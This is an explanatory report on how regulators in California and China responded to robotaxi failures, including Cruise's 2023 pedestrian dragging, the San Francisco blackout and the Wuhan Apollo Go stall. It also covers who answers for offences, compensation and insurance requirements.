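At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, traveling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

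Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, since it clears the lane and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. Cruise's software did not recognize that someone was trapped under the car, so pulling over put her at risk of further injury. Careful testing of ordinary driving would not have revealed this problem; someone had to ask what the car would do after it hit a person.

Cruise spoke to three agencies the next day, and each came away with a different account.

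| Agency | What Cruise provided on October 3 | When the agency had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Video that ended when the car first stopped | October 13, when the full video arrived |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the second movement | October 19, when the full video arrived |
| NHTSA | The full video, followed by a written report that left out the dragging | November 3, when Cruise corrected the written report |

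The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, which its order does not name. The commission's staff learned from the department on October 11 that a longer video existed. NHTSA had held the full video since the day after the crash, so California's regulators spent days looking for footage the federal government already had. The agencies seem to have had no formal arrangement for passing it on.

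The California Public Utilities Commission set out this sequence in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties. The ruling also objected to an October 24 blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with regulators. Under the commission's rules, a company can mislead regulators by omission without intending to.

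Cruise's intentions remain in dispute. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the whole video, that poor internet connections had interrupted it, and that they had expected it to need no explanation. The firm said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion looks generous given the later federal criminal case, in which prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record intended to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted submitting the false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

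### A suspension that became permanent

On October 24, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video, the department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, which the department would have to hold within 21 days, but the request would not delay the suspension. The police could impound any car that operated under a suspended permit.

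California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, although many accounts, including the Associated Press story in Newsday and the California Assembly's hearing paper, say it revoked them. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) uses "suspending", and the order came with a form for requesting reinstatement. The department set no end date and said it would not restore the permits until Cruise had corrected the faults to the department's satisfaction. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still show that it had improved.

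Under the commission's rules, the suspension automatically ended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. Restoring the permits would not necessarily have restored the service, because the commission could still suspend or revoke its own permit. In June 2024 the commission said the passenger permit would stay suspended and gave no date for reinstating it, according to NBC Bay Area. A company in this position has to persuade two agencies, and neither had published measurable criteria for letting it return.

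Two days after the suspension, Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in every other state. General Motors, its majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and used the technology in driver-assistance systems for its own cars. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California.

The penalties were small by comparison:

- In June 2024 the commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum available. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).
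- In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge, under a deal that deferred prosecution.

These fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of Cruise's size. The suspension cost far more, because Cruise could no longer run its business in its main city. Cruise also paid the injured woman a settlement.

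NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed supervision that no other American robotaxi company faced. It required Cruise to report every 90 days for at least two years on how many cars it ran and how far they drove in each zip code, on important software updates and on known traffic violations. Cruise also had to explain which measurements it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its operations. NHTSA signed the order almost a year after Cruise had stopped its driverless service, and General Motors ended the business less than three months later, so the reports were less useful than they would have been from a company with hundreds of driverless cars on the road.

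### Recalls of driving software

In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software that had made the taxi pull over. To recall a driverless fleet, a company usually files a description of the defect and the remedy with NHTSA and updates the software, which may not require taking the cars to a workshop. A recall applies to every car with the fault, in every state, while California can act only on cars within its borders.

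This suits a defect that a whole fleet shares. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because the software misjudged how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Waymo updated its software and recalled 444 cars. After Pony.ai's 2021 crash in California, which began with a rounding error, NHTSA accepted that the company had already corrected the code. The three recalled cars did not have to leave the road permanently.

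But the company designs the remedy, and NHTSA does not test the new software before the cars use it. In late 2025 the Austin school district counted five more times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses after an update meant to prevent this. A recall creates a public record of the defect and commits the company to correcting it, but it may not be clear whether the correction works until the cars use it on public roads.

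### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity and put traffic lights out across much of the city. According to the California Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars, so each stopped between one and a half and two times on average. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

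Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next day. Three days after the blackout, it blamed the rush of requests to remote staff and said its cars had driven through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. Waymo later updated its software to handle blackouts better. At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that police and fire crews had become "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, as Gioino reported.

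No agency cut Waymo's fleet or limited its hours. By June 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, since it began authorizing automated vehicles. On the night of the blackout it still had only its two drastic powers, and using either against a company with a strong safety record would have been disproportionate to one night of congestion. A regulator that can only close a company down will not act on most failures, even when it should.

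The blackout may also have been an easy test, since Waymo's cars could still contact its remote staff. A large earthquake could cut off both electricity and the mobile network when ambulances most need clear streets.

### California's graded restrictions and emergency duties

Since April 28, 2026, the department has been able to impose four kinds of partial restriction. Each would have given it something to do in 2023 or 2025 short of closing the service:

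- It can reduce the number of cars, across the whole fleet or in one area. In August 2023 it could have ordered the limit that Cruise accepted voluntarily.
- It can shrink the operational design domain, for instance by keeping cars off certain types of road or out of bad weather. After the blackout it could have barred cars from areas without working traffic lights.
- It can reduce the hours of operation.
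- It can require a test driver or support staff on board under certain conditions, which would put someone in the car who could move it.

A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has corrected the problem. This is a better route back than the one Cruise faced, because a company can return in steps and build a record at each one. The department still decides whether the data are sufficient. It can also act against a company that ignores a preliminary request for information, so officials have some leverage before they have proof of a defect.

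Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. The 53-minute wait during the blackout was more than 100 times this limit. Cars must also carry a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter standing next to one can reach someone who can stop it or help move it. Each company's plan for emergency crews must explain how to tell whether a car is driving itself, disconnect its power and remove it from the scene.

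Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which instructs it to keep its cars out of an area. During a building fire, for example, the message can clear robotaxis from nearby streets before they get in the way. It helps less when a car has already stalled there, because someone still has to move it.

The rule sets a time limit for answering calls from people but not requests from cars. On a night like December 20, a remote worker might answer the fire department's call in ten seconds and still have a queue of cars waiting.

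### The Wuhan stall

Apollo Go taxis began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to a police notice reported by TechNode (2026). In a video reported by GDN Online, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stalled. The Chinese news site Ifeng put the number at about 80 to 100. The police said no one was injured and passengers could get out, though some were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Online videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped taxis.

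Some passengers reached help much faster than others. One pressed the emergency button, spoke to an agent within seconds and left the car. Another said that the system cut off every emergency call and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. A third, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and moved off the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

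The police attributed the stall to a suspected "system failure", which explains little. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Several Chinese outlets have since stated as fact, without naming an official source, that a cloud failure cut the cars off and made them stop where they were.

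Some evidence suggests that the cars stopped because they lost their network connection. Many stopped at about the same time, an automated message in Lu's car mentioned a "network issue", and a customer service agent gave another passenger a similar explanation. Lu's car could evidently still drive once the emergency system responded. But agents under pressure may repeat a guess, and a faulty software update or a mistaken command from the servers could also stop many cars together. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cars lost their connection, the company should make sure they can reach the roadside without one. If a bad command stopped them, it needs better checks on what its servers can send.

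On April 2 an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the city was investigating the cause and would publish its findings. FintecDaily (2026) reported on September 5 that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had corrected. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the third-quarter results Baidu released in November, gives no explanation either, but repeats the company's claim to an excellent safety record over more than 390 million kilometers.

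The new national standard, which takes effect in July 2027, may nevertheless address the suspected fault. Ifeng reported in July that the final draft of GB 44721-2026 required a car to control itself safely when communications were unstable or remote assistance failed. Regulators have not publicly confirmed that Apollo Go's cars lacked this ability.

### The freeze and the return

In early April, three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called in officials from cities with robotaxis or automated-driving pilots. The agencies told local governments to review their programs and strengthen safety monitoring. China had also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, an April 29 Bloomberg report in The Star. The freeze prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting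 new test projects or expanding to other cities.

This account comes entirely from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg without permission. The three ministries did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The report is credible because it matches the later resumption and includes details of the meeting, but no published order gives the freeze a start date or legal basis, and officials did not publicly set conditions for ending it. The freeze was at least the second such pause after a controversy involving Baidu, following one in late 2024.

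Existing fleets kept running during the freeze. Pony.ai said at the time that its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were operating normally, and WeRide said the same of its services in China. Only Apollo Go's Wuhan service had stopped, pending the local investigation. Baidu's customer service had confirmed that suspension on April 1, although an agent had also told Wang that the service had resumed. It isn't clear whether Baidu or the city decided to suspend the service.

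China had begun issuing new permits again by July 23, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, another Bloomberg report, carried by The Star, adds that the national review had ended in late June and that permits were returning gradually, starting in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, for trials in Shenzhen.

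Apollo Go's return to Wuhan was gradual too. Residents posted videos of its cars from early July, some with safety drivers, but on July 9 most of the fleet was still parked under covers in remote lots. On August 3 Ifeng reported that people could again book rides in Caidian, Hanyang and the city's economic development zone. These areas are mostly outside the crowded center. Users later told FintecDaily that they could get a car in the development zone, but that orders in Caidian went unanswered for long periods.

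Wuhan thus appears to have used two of the restrictions that California wrote into its rules that spring, a smaller area and staff on board. This was a sensible way to bring back a fleet whose weakness had appeared when many cars were running. But without the investigation's findings, residents could not know what standard the cars had to meet before they returned, or what would justify letting them back into the center.

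### The Zhuzhou crash

A much more serious injury crash in China had drawn a narrower response. On December 6, 2025, a robotaxi ran over two pedestrians at a crosswalk in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province. One was trapped under the car, and both went into intensive care. The operator, a Shanghai bike-sharing company called Hello, had begun its trial there only weeks earlier. The authorities suspended its operations in Zhuzhou, according to The Wire China.

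A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that the road was wet from cleaning and the car could not stop in time. The same person thought Hello had tried to do in months what had taken other companies years. When the article appeared the following month, the cause was still officially unclear and the company had not publicly addressed the crash.

Hello had acquired its cars from Apollo Go. If the fault lay in the vehicle or its software, other cities had reason to worry. Slow braking on a wet road, however, might have pointed to how Hello maintained and supervised the cars. Investigators would have to identify the cause before they could decide how widely to act. No nationwide freeze followed, as far as the published reports show.

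A little over sixteen weeks later, a stall that injured nobody did lead to one, so the authorities did not respond in proportion to the injuries. Scale may explain the difference, since a hundred stranded cars show that a single fault can paralyze a city's roads, while one car that fails to brake can look like a local problem. Publicity and the size of the company may also have mattered.

### Automatic suspension in Shanghai and a proposed national power

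Shanghai requires a company to suspend the relevant activities itself after a crash with injuries or certain other events, so the decision to stop is not left entirely to officials. No meeting would be needed before the company acted, and an official could not protect a favored company by doing nothing. The rule would cover a stall like Wuhan's only if the stall qualified as an event that causes major public concern.

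An automatic rule also applies to events that are not the company's fault. American companies have reported 218 injury crashes since 2021, about one every eight days. If each had stopped a whole fleet until investigators finished, the larger companies' cars would have been parked much of the time, including after crashes in which a human driver had hit a stationary robotaxi. The rule can work for Shanghai's fleets of a few dozen cars, but as they grow, how disruptive it is will depend largely on whether "relevant activities" means the car involved, its route or the entire fleet.

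The draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would add a national power to suspend automated driving systems. Under Article 101, the public security ministry and other departments would organize risk assessments of automated driving functions, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. If a system posed a risk to road safety, the authorities could order the manufacturer or importer to suspend or stop its use. They could also require remedies such as a recall or repairs.

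The power in the bill's Article 101 would improve on a freeze without a published order, because officials could direct it at one company's system, including cars already on the road. NHTSA has no comparable operating permit to suspend, and its recalls generally follow an investigation that can last many months. But Article 101, as the guide summarizes it, does not require the authorities to publish their assessment. It also concerns the manufacturer and the driving system, so it may not suit cases where a fleet stalls because an operator has too few remote staff. Until the bill passes, a company's permission depends on each city's rules and on what the ministries tell the cities to do.

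### How long each step took

The table counts days from each failure.

| Failure | First restriction | Public explanation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise collides with a fire truck, August 17, 2023 | Day 1: fleet halved by agreement | Day 1: department's statement | No return to full size reported before the October suspension |
| Cruise drags a pedestrian, October 2, 2023 | Day 22: driverless permits suspended | Day 22: department's statement and legal grounds | Never |
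| Hello hits two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, December 6, 2025 | Local operations suspended, date not reported | None by the following month | Not reported |
| San Francisco blackout, December 20, 2025 | None from regulators; Waymo paused the same evening | Day 3: Waymo's own account | Day 1 |
| Apollo Go stalls in Wuhan, March 31, 2026 | Day 1: Wuhan service suspended. Day 29: national permit freeze reported | None found by day 230 | Day 114: new permits reported. Day 125: rides available in parts of Wuhan |

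The 29 days end on the date of the news report, but the freeze may have begun earlier in April. Cruise's 22 days include ten after the first meeting when the department did not have the full video, so a more open company might have lost its permits sooner, or perhaps kept them with conditions.

In the fastest US responses, Waymo chose to pause service within hours, and Cruise cut its fleet within a day under an agreement. Apollo Go's Wuhan service closed the day after its failure, though it is unclear whether Baidu or the city made the decision. California took 22 days to formally suspend Cruise, and China took up to 29 days to impose its national freeze. China's advantage in speed is therefore smaller than the Wuhan case suggests, and it may not exist for a first response.

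China can clearly apply restrictions more widely. Its central government could halt expansion by every company in every city, apparently without new legislation. California's order did not apply in Texas or Arizona, where Cruise also operated, and Cruise stopped there voluntarily. If Cruise had refused, federal officials would have had to find a defect and press for a recall while the cars kept driving.

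### Stopping one company or the whole industry

The best argument for a nationwide freeze is that regulators did not yet know how many companies shared the problem. If Apollo Go's cars stopped because they depended on a network connection, Pony.ai's and WeRide's might have had the same weakness. Pausing growth for a few months does less harm than discovering a shared weakness with ten times as many cars on the road. The freeze also gave city officials who had been competing to attract robotaxi companies a reason to review them properly, since no city could gain by hurrying.

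The freeze was still poorly suited to that worry. If other companies' cars could stall in the same way, the danger came from the thousands already on the road, which kept operating. Cutting the network connection to some of each company's cars on a closed track would have tested the suspected fault directly. The industry-wide review may have included such tests, but nobody has published what it examined.

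A freeze also punishes companies that did nothing wrong. Pony.ai and WeRide shares fell by around 2% on the day of the report, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%. If one company's failure stops everyone's growth, each company gains less from being safer than its rivals. Restricting only the company at fault preserves that incentive, and Waymo kept expanding after Cruise left the market. But this works only if the regulator can tell careful operators from careless ones, which California struggled to do when it depended on Cruise's account of its own crash.

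Because California's suspension order is public, any engineer can read it and ask whether another company's car would also try to pull over with someone underneath. Critics could also test the department's reasoning, and Cruise had a right to a hearing. In China, officials may have privately told companies what caused the Wuhan stall. That would give the industry much of the same benefit, but passengers would still not know the cause.

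Some secrecy could be justified, because if a server fault can strand a hundred cars, a detailed description of the fault might help someone strand them deliberately. Officials could withhold the technical details and still say whether the cars lost their network connection and whether they can now pull over without it.

Publishing the cause would also have let the authorities end the freeze company by company, so those whose cars had passed a test for the fault could have expanded in May. Instead, companies went into the same national review whether they had already solved the problem or never considered it.

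## Who pays and who is penalized when a driverless car does harm

Stopping a fleet may prevent further injuries, but it does not compensate people already hurt. After a driverless car breaks a rule or injures somebody, the law must settle who answers to the police for the offence, who compensates the injured person, and who bears the final loss after insurers and companies have claimed from one another.

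When a person drives a private car, the driver is usually both penalized for traffic violations and held liable for injuries. A robotaxi in Shanghai may involve a taxi firm that runs it, a software company that wrote the driving system and a carmaker that built the rest. A law that penalizes one of them when the car runs a red light does not settle which of them must compensate someone the car injures, though news reports in both countries often treat these as the same question.

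### Who answers for a traffic offence in China

Shenzhen changed its liability rule for automated cars in 2026. Under the 2022 text, as adopted by the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, the police penalized the driver if the car had one, even if the software ran a red light. They penalized the owner or manager (the person or firm in charge of the car) only when a Level 5 car had no driver. According to Qianlong's *深圳将全域开放无人驾驶* (2026), since July 1, 2026, the driver of a Level 4 or Level 5 car has been liable if the system was off, and the owner or manager if it was on. That account does not mention Level 3, so a person who lets a Level 3 car drive through a traffic jam is apparently still liable for what it does there.

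These articles apply only to registered cars, and nearly every robotaxi in Shenzhen is still in a trial. The regulations leave offences and crashes during trials to the trial rules, which rely largely on ordinary traffic law. This makes little practical difference, because the company that applies for a trial also takes responsibility for it.

Like Shenzhen's amendment, Article 21 of Jiaxing's rules makes the owner or manager responsible for offences caused by the automated system. Article 97 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would instead have the police pursue the manufacturer or importer. A manufacturer that thought the offence had nothing to do with the automated system would have to prove it.

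For a private car, the national draft has the better rule, because the manufacturer can make the software more careful at junctions and the owner cannot. The better rule for taxis is less clear, because the owner or manager is a business that cleans the sensors, hires the remote staff and decides whether to send cars out in fog, all of which affect how the cars behave. If a taxi blocks a bus lane because nobody in the control room answered its request, the operator is mostly to blame. But because the system was active, Article 97 would first hold the manufacturer responsible. The manufacturer would then have to show that the offence was unrelated to the system or recover the money under its contract with the operator.

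It may also be hard to say who the manufacturer is. Toyota, BAIC and GAC build Pony.ai's newest robotaxis, and Pony.ai writes the software that drives them. Read literally, Article 97 could make a carmaker responsible for how another company's software drives. Article 103 leaves the details of handling offences to later measures by the public security ministry and other departments, and those measures could resolve this.

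Liability then depends on proving what the car was doing. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology argues in National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026) that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof, since drivers rarely hold the full vehicle data. Ji also told the newspaper that future rules should require tamper-resistant records of whether the system was active, when a person took over, the car's speed and the signals to its brakes and steering. The hardest cases involve Level 3 cars that hand control back to the driver a second or two before impact. That dispute does not arise when a taxi has no one in the driver's seat, unless a remote driver had taken over.

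The penalties are very small. Current national law caps the fine for an ordinary moving violation at 200 yuan (about $28), although special economic zones such as Shenzhen can set higher ones. Human drivers worry more about demerit points, which can lead to the loss of a license. Shenzhen's 2022 rules excluded points when the owner or manager of a driverless car takes the penalty, which makes sense because a company has no driver's license to lose. But that leaves only a fine, which is too small to matter to a robotaxi company. Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese passenger-car industry association, says traffic police trained to deal with drivers will have to learn how to enforce the law against driving systems.

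None of this helps drivers who use only driver assistance. In a guiding case that the Supreme People's Court published in February 2026, a drunk man used an illegal device to fool the system's monitoring and lay in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. The court treated him as the driver, and he received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

### California's notices of noncompliance

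Until this summer, a California police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn could do little about it. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Parking fines were easier to issue because they attach to the car. The Washington Post found that San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, totaling $65,065, or about $110 each.

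Since July 1, 2026, an officer has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. (The California Assembly gives the starting date as January 1, but Inside Global Tech and the legislation point to July.) The notice records the alleged violation, the license plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The officer leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases.

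News reports have called these notices tickets, but they carry no set fine and no points. The Assembly's paper identifies other gaps. The police need not send the department a copy, and they have no clear way to check that the company did so. It is also unclear what the department will do with a notice once it arrives. A company that lost or deliberately withheld a notice might never be found out. Having the officer send the department a copy would close this gap at almost no cost.

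The lack of a fine matters less than it seems, because a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a big company. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, made this point to Rodriguez (2026) in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. Koopman sees some merit in the argument that counting violations is enough to motivate a company, but he cares more about what happens afterward. The department can now order a company to reduce its fleet or operating hours, a far heavier penalty than any traffic fine, and it can demand information about violations. Companies must also report their mileage, so the department could calculate each company's notices per million miles.

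Such a rate could still mislead. A company whose cars work downtown, where police are more likely to see them, will receive more notices than one in the suburbs. Officers may also stop writing notices if the notices seem to have no effect, and the falling rate would then look like better driving.

The notice also works only if an officer can tell whether a person or the system was driving. That is clear when a robotaxi's driver's seat is empty, but not when someone is sitting in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car. California therefore requires a visible sign that the system is engaged. Shenzhen has required an outside light since 2022, and a draft Chinese national standard, open for comment until December 19, would require blue-green lamps on cars at Level 3 and above.

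### Who pays the injured person in China

When a car hurts a pedestrian in China, the car's compulsory insurance pays first, up to its limits, under Article 76 of the current Road Traffic Safety Law. The car's side owes the rest and can reduce its share only by proving that the pedestrian was at fault. Even if the car did nothing wrong, the car's side may owe up to 10% of the remainder. A pedestrian who deliberately caused the collision gets nothing. The victim of a driverless car therefore doesn't have to prove that the software drove badly, which would otherwise be the hardest thing to prove.

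Shenzhen's regulations specify who must pay compensation on the car's side. The 2022 text made the owner and manager liable when a fully automated car had no driver, and the 2026 amendment extends this to Level 4 cars whose system was active. Most other places set only a general rule, according to the abstract of *Comparative Study on the Liability Rules for Traffic Accidents*, a Chinese law-journal article. Like Shenzhen's amended rules, the study treats crashes differently depending on whether the system was on. It recommends ordinary crash rules when the system is off and product liability, with some additions, when it is on.

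None of the draft national law's articles on automated driving specifies who compensates a victim when the system was driving. Chinese headlines announcing that carmakers will bear liability for automated driving are right about fines but wrong, or at least premature, about compensation for injuries.

The Supreme People's Court filled part of the gap on September 7, 2026, with an opinion of 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results in such disputes. The opinion guides judges in applying existing law and is not legislation. Under it, liability for harm involving AI depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, as traffic law does for pedestrians.

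Under Article 11, compensation for a car crash follows the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, whether the car was automated or only had driver assistance. If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim may claim from the producer or the seller. Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026) summarizes a commentary by the court's research staff that sets out two steps for judges. They first determine each side's responsibility for the crash under traffic law, as if the car were an ordinary one. They then decide, from the cause of the crash, who on the car's side should finally bear the loss.

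For driver assistance, Article 11 also lets the victim sue the driver and the manufacturer together when a defect and the driver's mistake combine to cause the harm. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can work out the shares. This helps the victim when the driver has little money and too little insurance.

The opinion contains no matching rule for automated cars. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that this is mainly because such a car has no driver whose fault could be weighed against the defect. Zhang did not rule out that someone in the car might be liable for failing to supervise it. He also thought too few automated cars were on the road, outside trials, for the court to draw a rule from. The court's restraint is defensible, but people in control rooms do supervise robotaxis. If a pedestrian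 is hurt because the software misjudged a gap and a remote safety officer was not watching, a judge will have to divide the blame between them without guidance.

The opinion's section on evidence may be the most useful part for victims. To find out why a crash happened, a court may require a manufacturer, seller, operator or anyone else who controls the data to hand over true and complete event records, as far as the case requires. Under the court's general rules of evidence, a judge may accept the other side's account if a party withholds evidence without good reason, so a company that loses its records risks having the victim's account accepted.

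### Who bears the loss in the end

Article 54 of Shenzhen's 2022 regulation lets a driver, owner or manager who has paid compensation recover it from the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car caused the damage. Accounts of the 2026 amendment describe no change to that right. The aim is to pay the victim before the companies settle who was at fault.

How well this works depends on who has to prove the defect. Under the 2022 rule, a private driver whose Level 3 or Level 4 car hit someone while driving itself had to compensate the victim. To recover the money, the driver then had to prove a software defect against the company that held the software. A taxi operator with engineers and its own logs is in a much better position to do this. A firm such as Waymo, which writes the software and runs the taxis, can recover money only from its suppliers.

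Chinese product liability law does not require the victim to prove that the producer was careless, but someone must still prove that the car was defective. The producer can avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went into circulation. This defence suits products that stay the same after sale, such as a drug or a bridge bolt. A car's software may change every few weeks, and it is unsettled whether each update counts as a new product for this purpose. Insurers told National Business Daily that the question of who bears the risk from updates is one reason they have been slow to design policies.

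### Negligence and defects in American courts

American law mostly leaves compensation to state courts, and a victim usually sues on two grounds. For negligence, the victim must show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. For product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless.

Negligence is harder to judge when a computer is driving. A court can ask whether a careful person would have seen the cyclist, but the company may reply that its duty was to design and test the software carefully, and that it did. In the first notable lawsuit over a driverless test car, filed in January 2018, the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors after one of Cruise's test cars abandoned a lane change in San Francisco and knocked him down. GM's answer to the complaint avoided this difficulty by admitting that the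 car itself had to drive with reasonable care, though it denied that the car had failed to do so. The case settled that year. If courts accept that admission as the general rule, a robotaxi will be held to the same standard as a human driver, and victims will not need an expert in neural networks.

Product liability is harder for victims to use, although California eases their burden of proof. Its supreme court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This resembles the burden that Article 97 would put on Chinese manufacturers, though *Barker* concerns injuries rather than traffic offences. The victim must still prove the link between design and injury, which for driving software means using logs, simulations and expensive expert witnesses. It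 is also unsettled whether a company that sells rides but not the car has supplied a product.

State laws on who counts as the operator decide less than their wording suggests:

| State | Operator when the system is driving |
|---|---|
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system, but only for judging compliance with traffic law |
| Florida | The system itself |
| Georgia | The person who causes the car to move with the system engaged |
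| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever causes the system to engage |

Florida's definition of a driverless car's operator is the oddest, because it names the software. Software cannot pay a fine or attend a trial, so a court still has to identify the company behind it. California's definition could be stretched to cover a passenger who taps the button that starts the ride. None of these laws specifies how much a jury should award an injured pedestrian or who should pay.

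### Settlements, arbitration and what juries do

The best-known American cases have ended in settlements, so there is little precedent. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and the company settled with her family within about ten days. Prosecutors charged the test driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

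Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged in San Francisco, roughly four to six times the total fines that regulators and prosecutors collected from the company over the incident. The private claim was therefore a larger financial deterrent than the fines, although losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the payment or the fines.

A driverless taxi company can be sued over more than how its cars drive. In June 2025 Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued Waymo in San Francisco. According to her complaint, a passenger getting out of a stopped Waymo opened the door into her path, and the impact threw her into a second Waymo. She alleges that the feature meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists did not work. The passenger opened the door, but Waymo's software controlled where the car stopped and Waymo designed the warning, so a jury could reasonably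 divide the blame in several ways.

Waymo's terms of service, like Uber's, send most disputes with riders to private arbitration, where there is no jury and usually no public record. Pedestrians have not agreed to these terms and can normally go to court. But in 2024 a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple badly hurt in an Uber could not sue the company in court, because someone had accepted its terms on the wife's account while ordering food. A robotaxi company could at least argue that a pedestrian with its app on their phone must also go to arbitration.

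Verdicts on driver assistance give some idea of how jurors reason, though they concern cars with a human at the wheel. Juries in two California trials sided with Tesla in 2023, and jurors in one said the company had clearly warned drivers to pay attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found against Tesla over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Jurors put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

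Jurors in these cases seem to have started with the driver's mistake and asked how far the company had encouraged it. When the driver's seat is empty, it is not obvious who bears the driver's share of the blame. Other people on the road, such as a jaywalker or the hit-and-run driver in the Cruise case, may bear some of it, and the company will bear the rest.

The outcome of the Miami case also depended on the car's record of the crash. Tesla had said it could not find this record, but an expert hired by the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's computer. Few people with a lesser injury, such as a broken leg, could afford to hire such an expert.

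### How much insurance, and for whom

Insurance decides whether any of these rights is worth having, and the required sums vary enormously.

| Where | Minimum cover | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China, every car | 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) per crash | People outside the car and their property, with at most 18,000 yuan for medical treatment |
| China, cars in national trials | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per car | Liability for crashes, on top of the compulsory policy |
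| Shenzhen, registered automated cars | No sum in the regulations | Third parties and, in passenger vehicles, the passengers |
| California | $5 million per company | Court judgments for injury, death and property damage |
| Florida, driverless ride services | $1 million | Injury, death and property damage |
| Texas | $30,000 per person and $60,000 per crash for injuries, as for any car | Injuries to others, plus $25,000 for property |

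California sets the highest figure, $5 million, but it applies to a whole company rather than to each car. A California company with 1,000 cars could meet the requirement with that amount, while a Chinese operator with 100 trial cars needs cover with a nominal total of 500 million yuan, or about $70 million. California also accepts a bond or proof that the company can pay from its own funds. The low requirement makes no difference if the operator is a subsidiary of Alphabet, but if a start-up went bankrupt soon after a bad crash, the people hurt might not be fully compensated.

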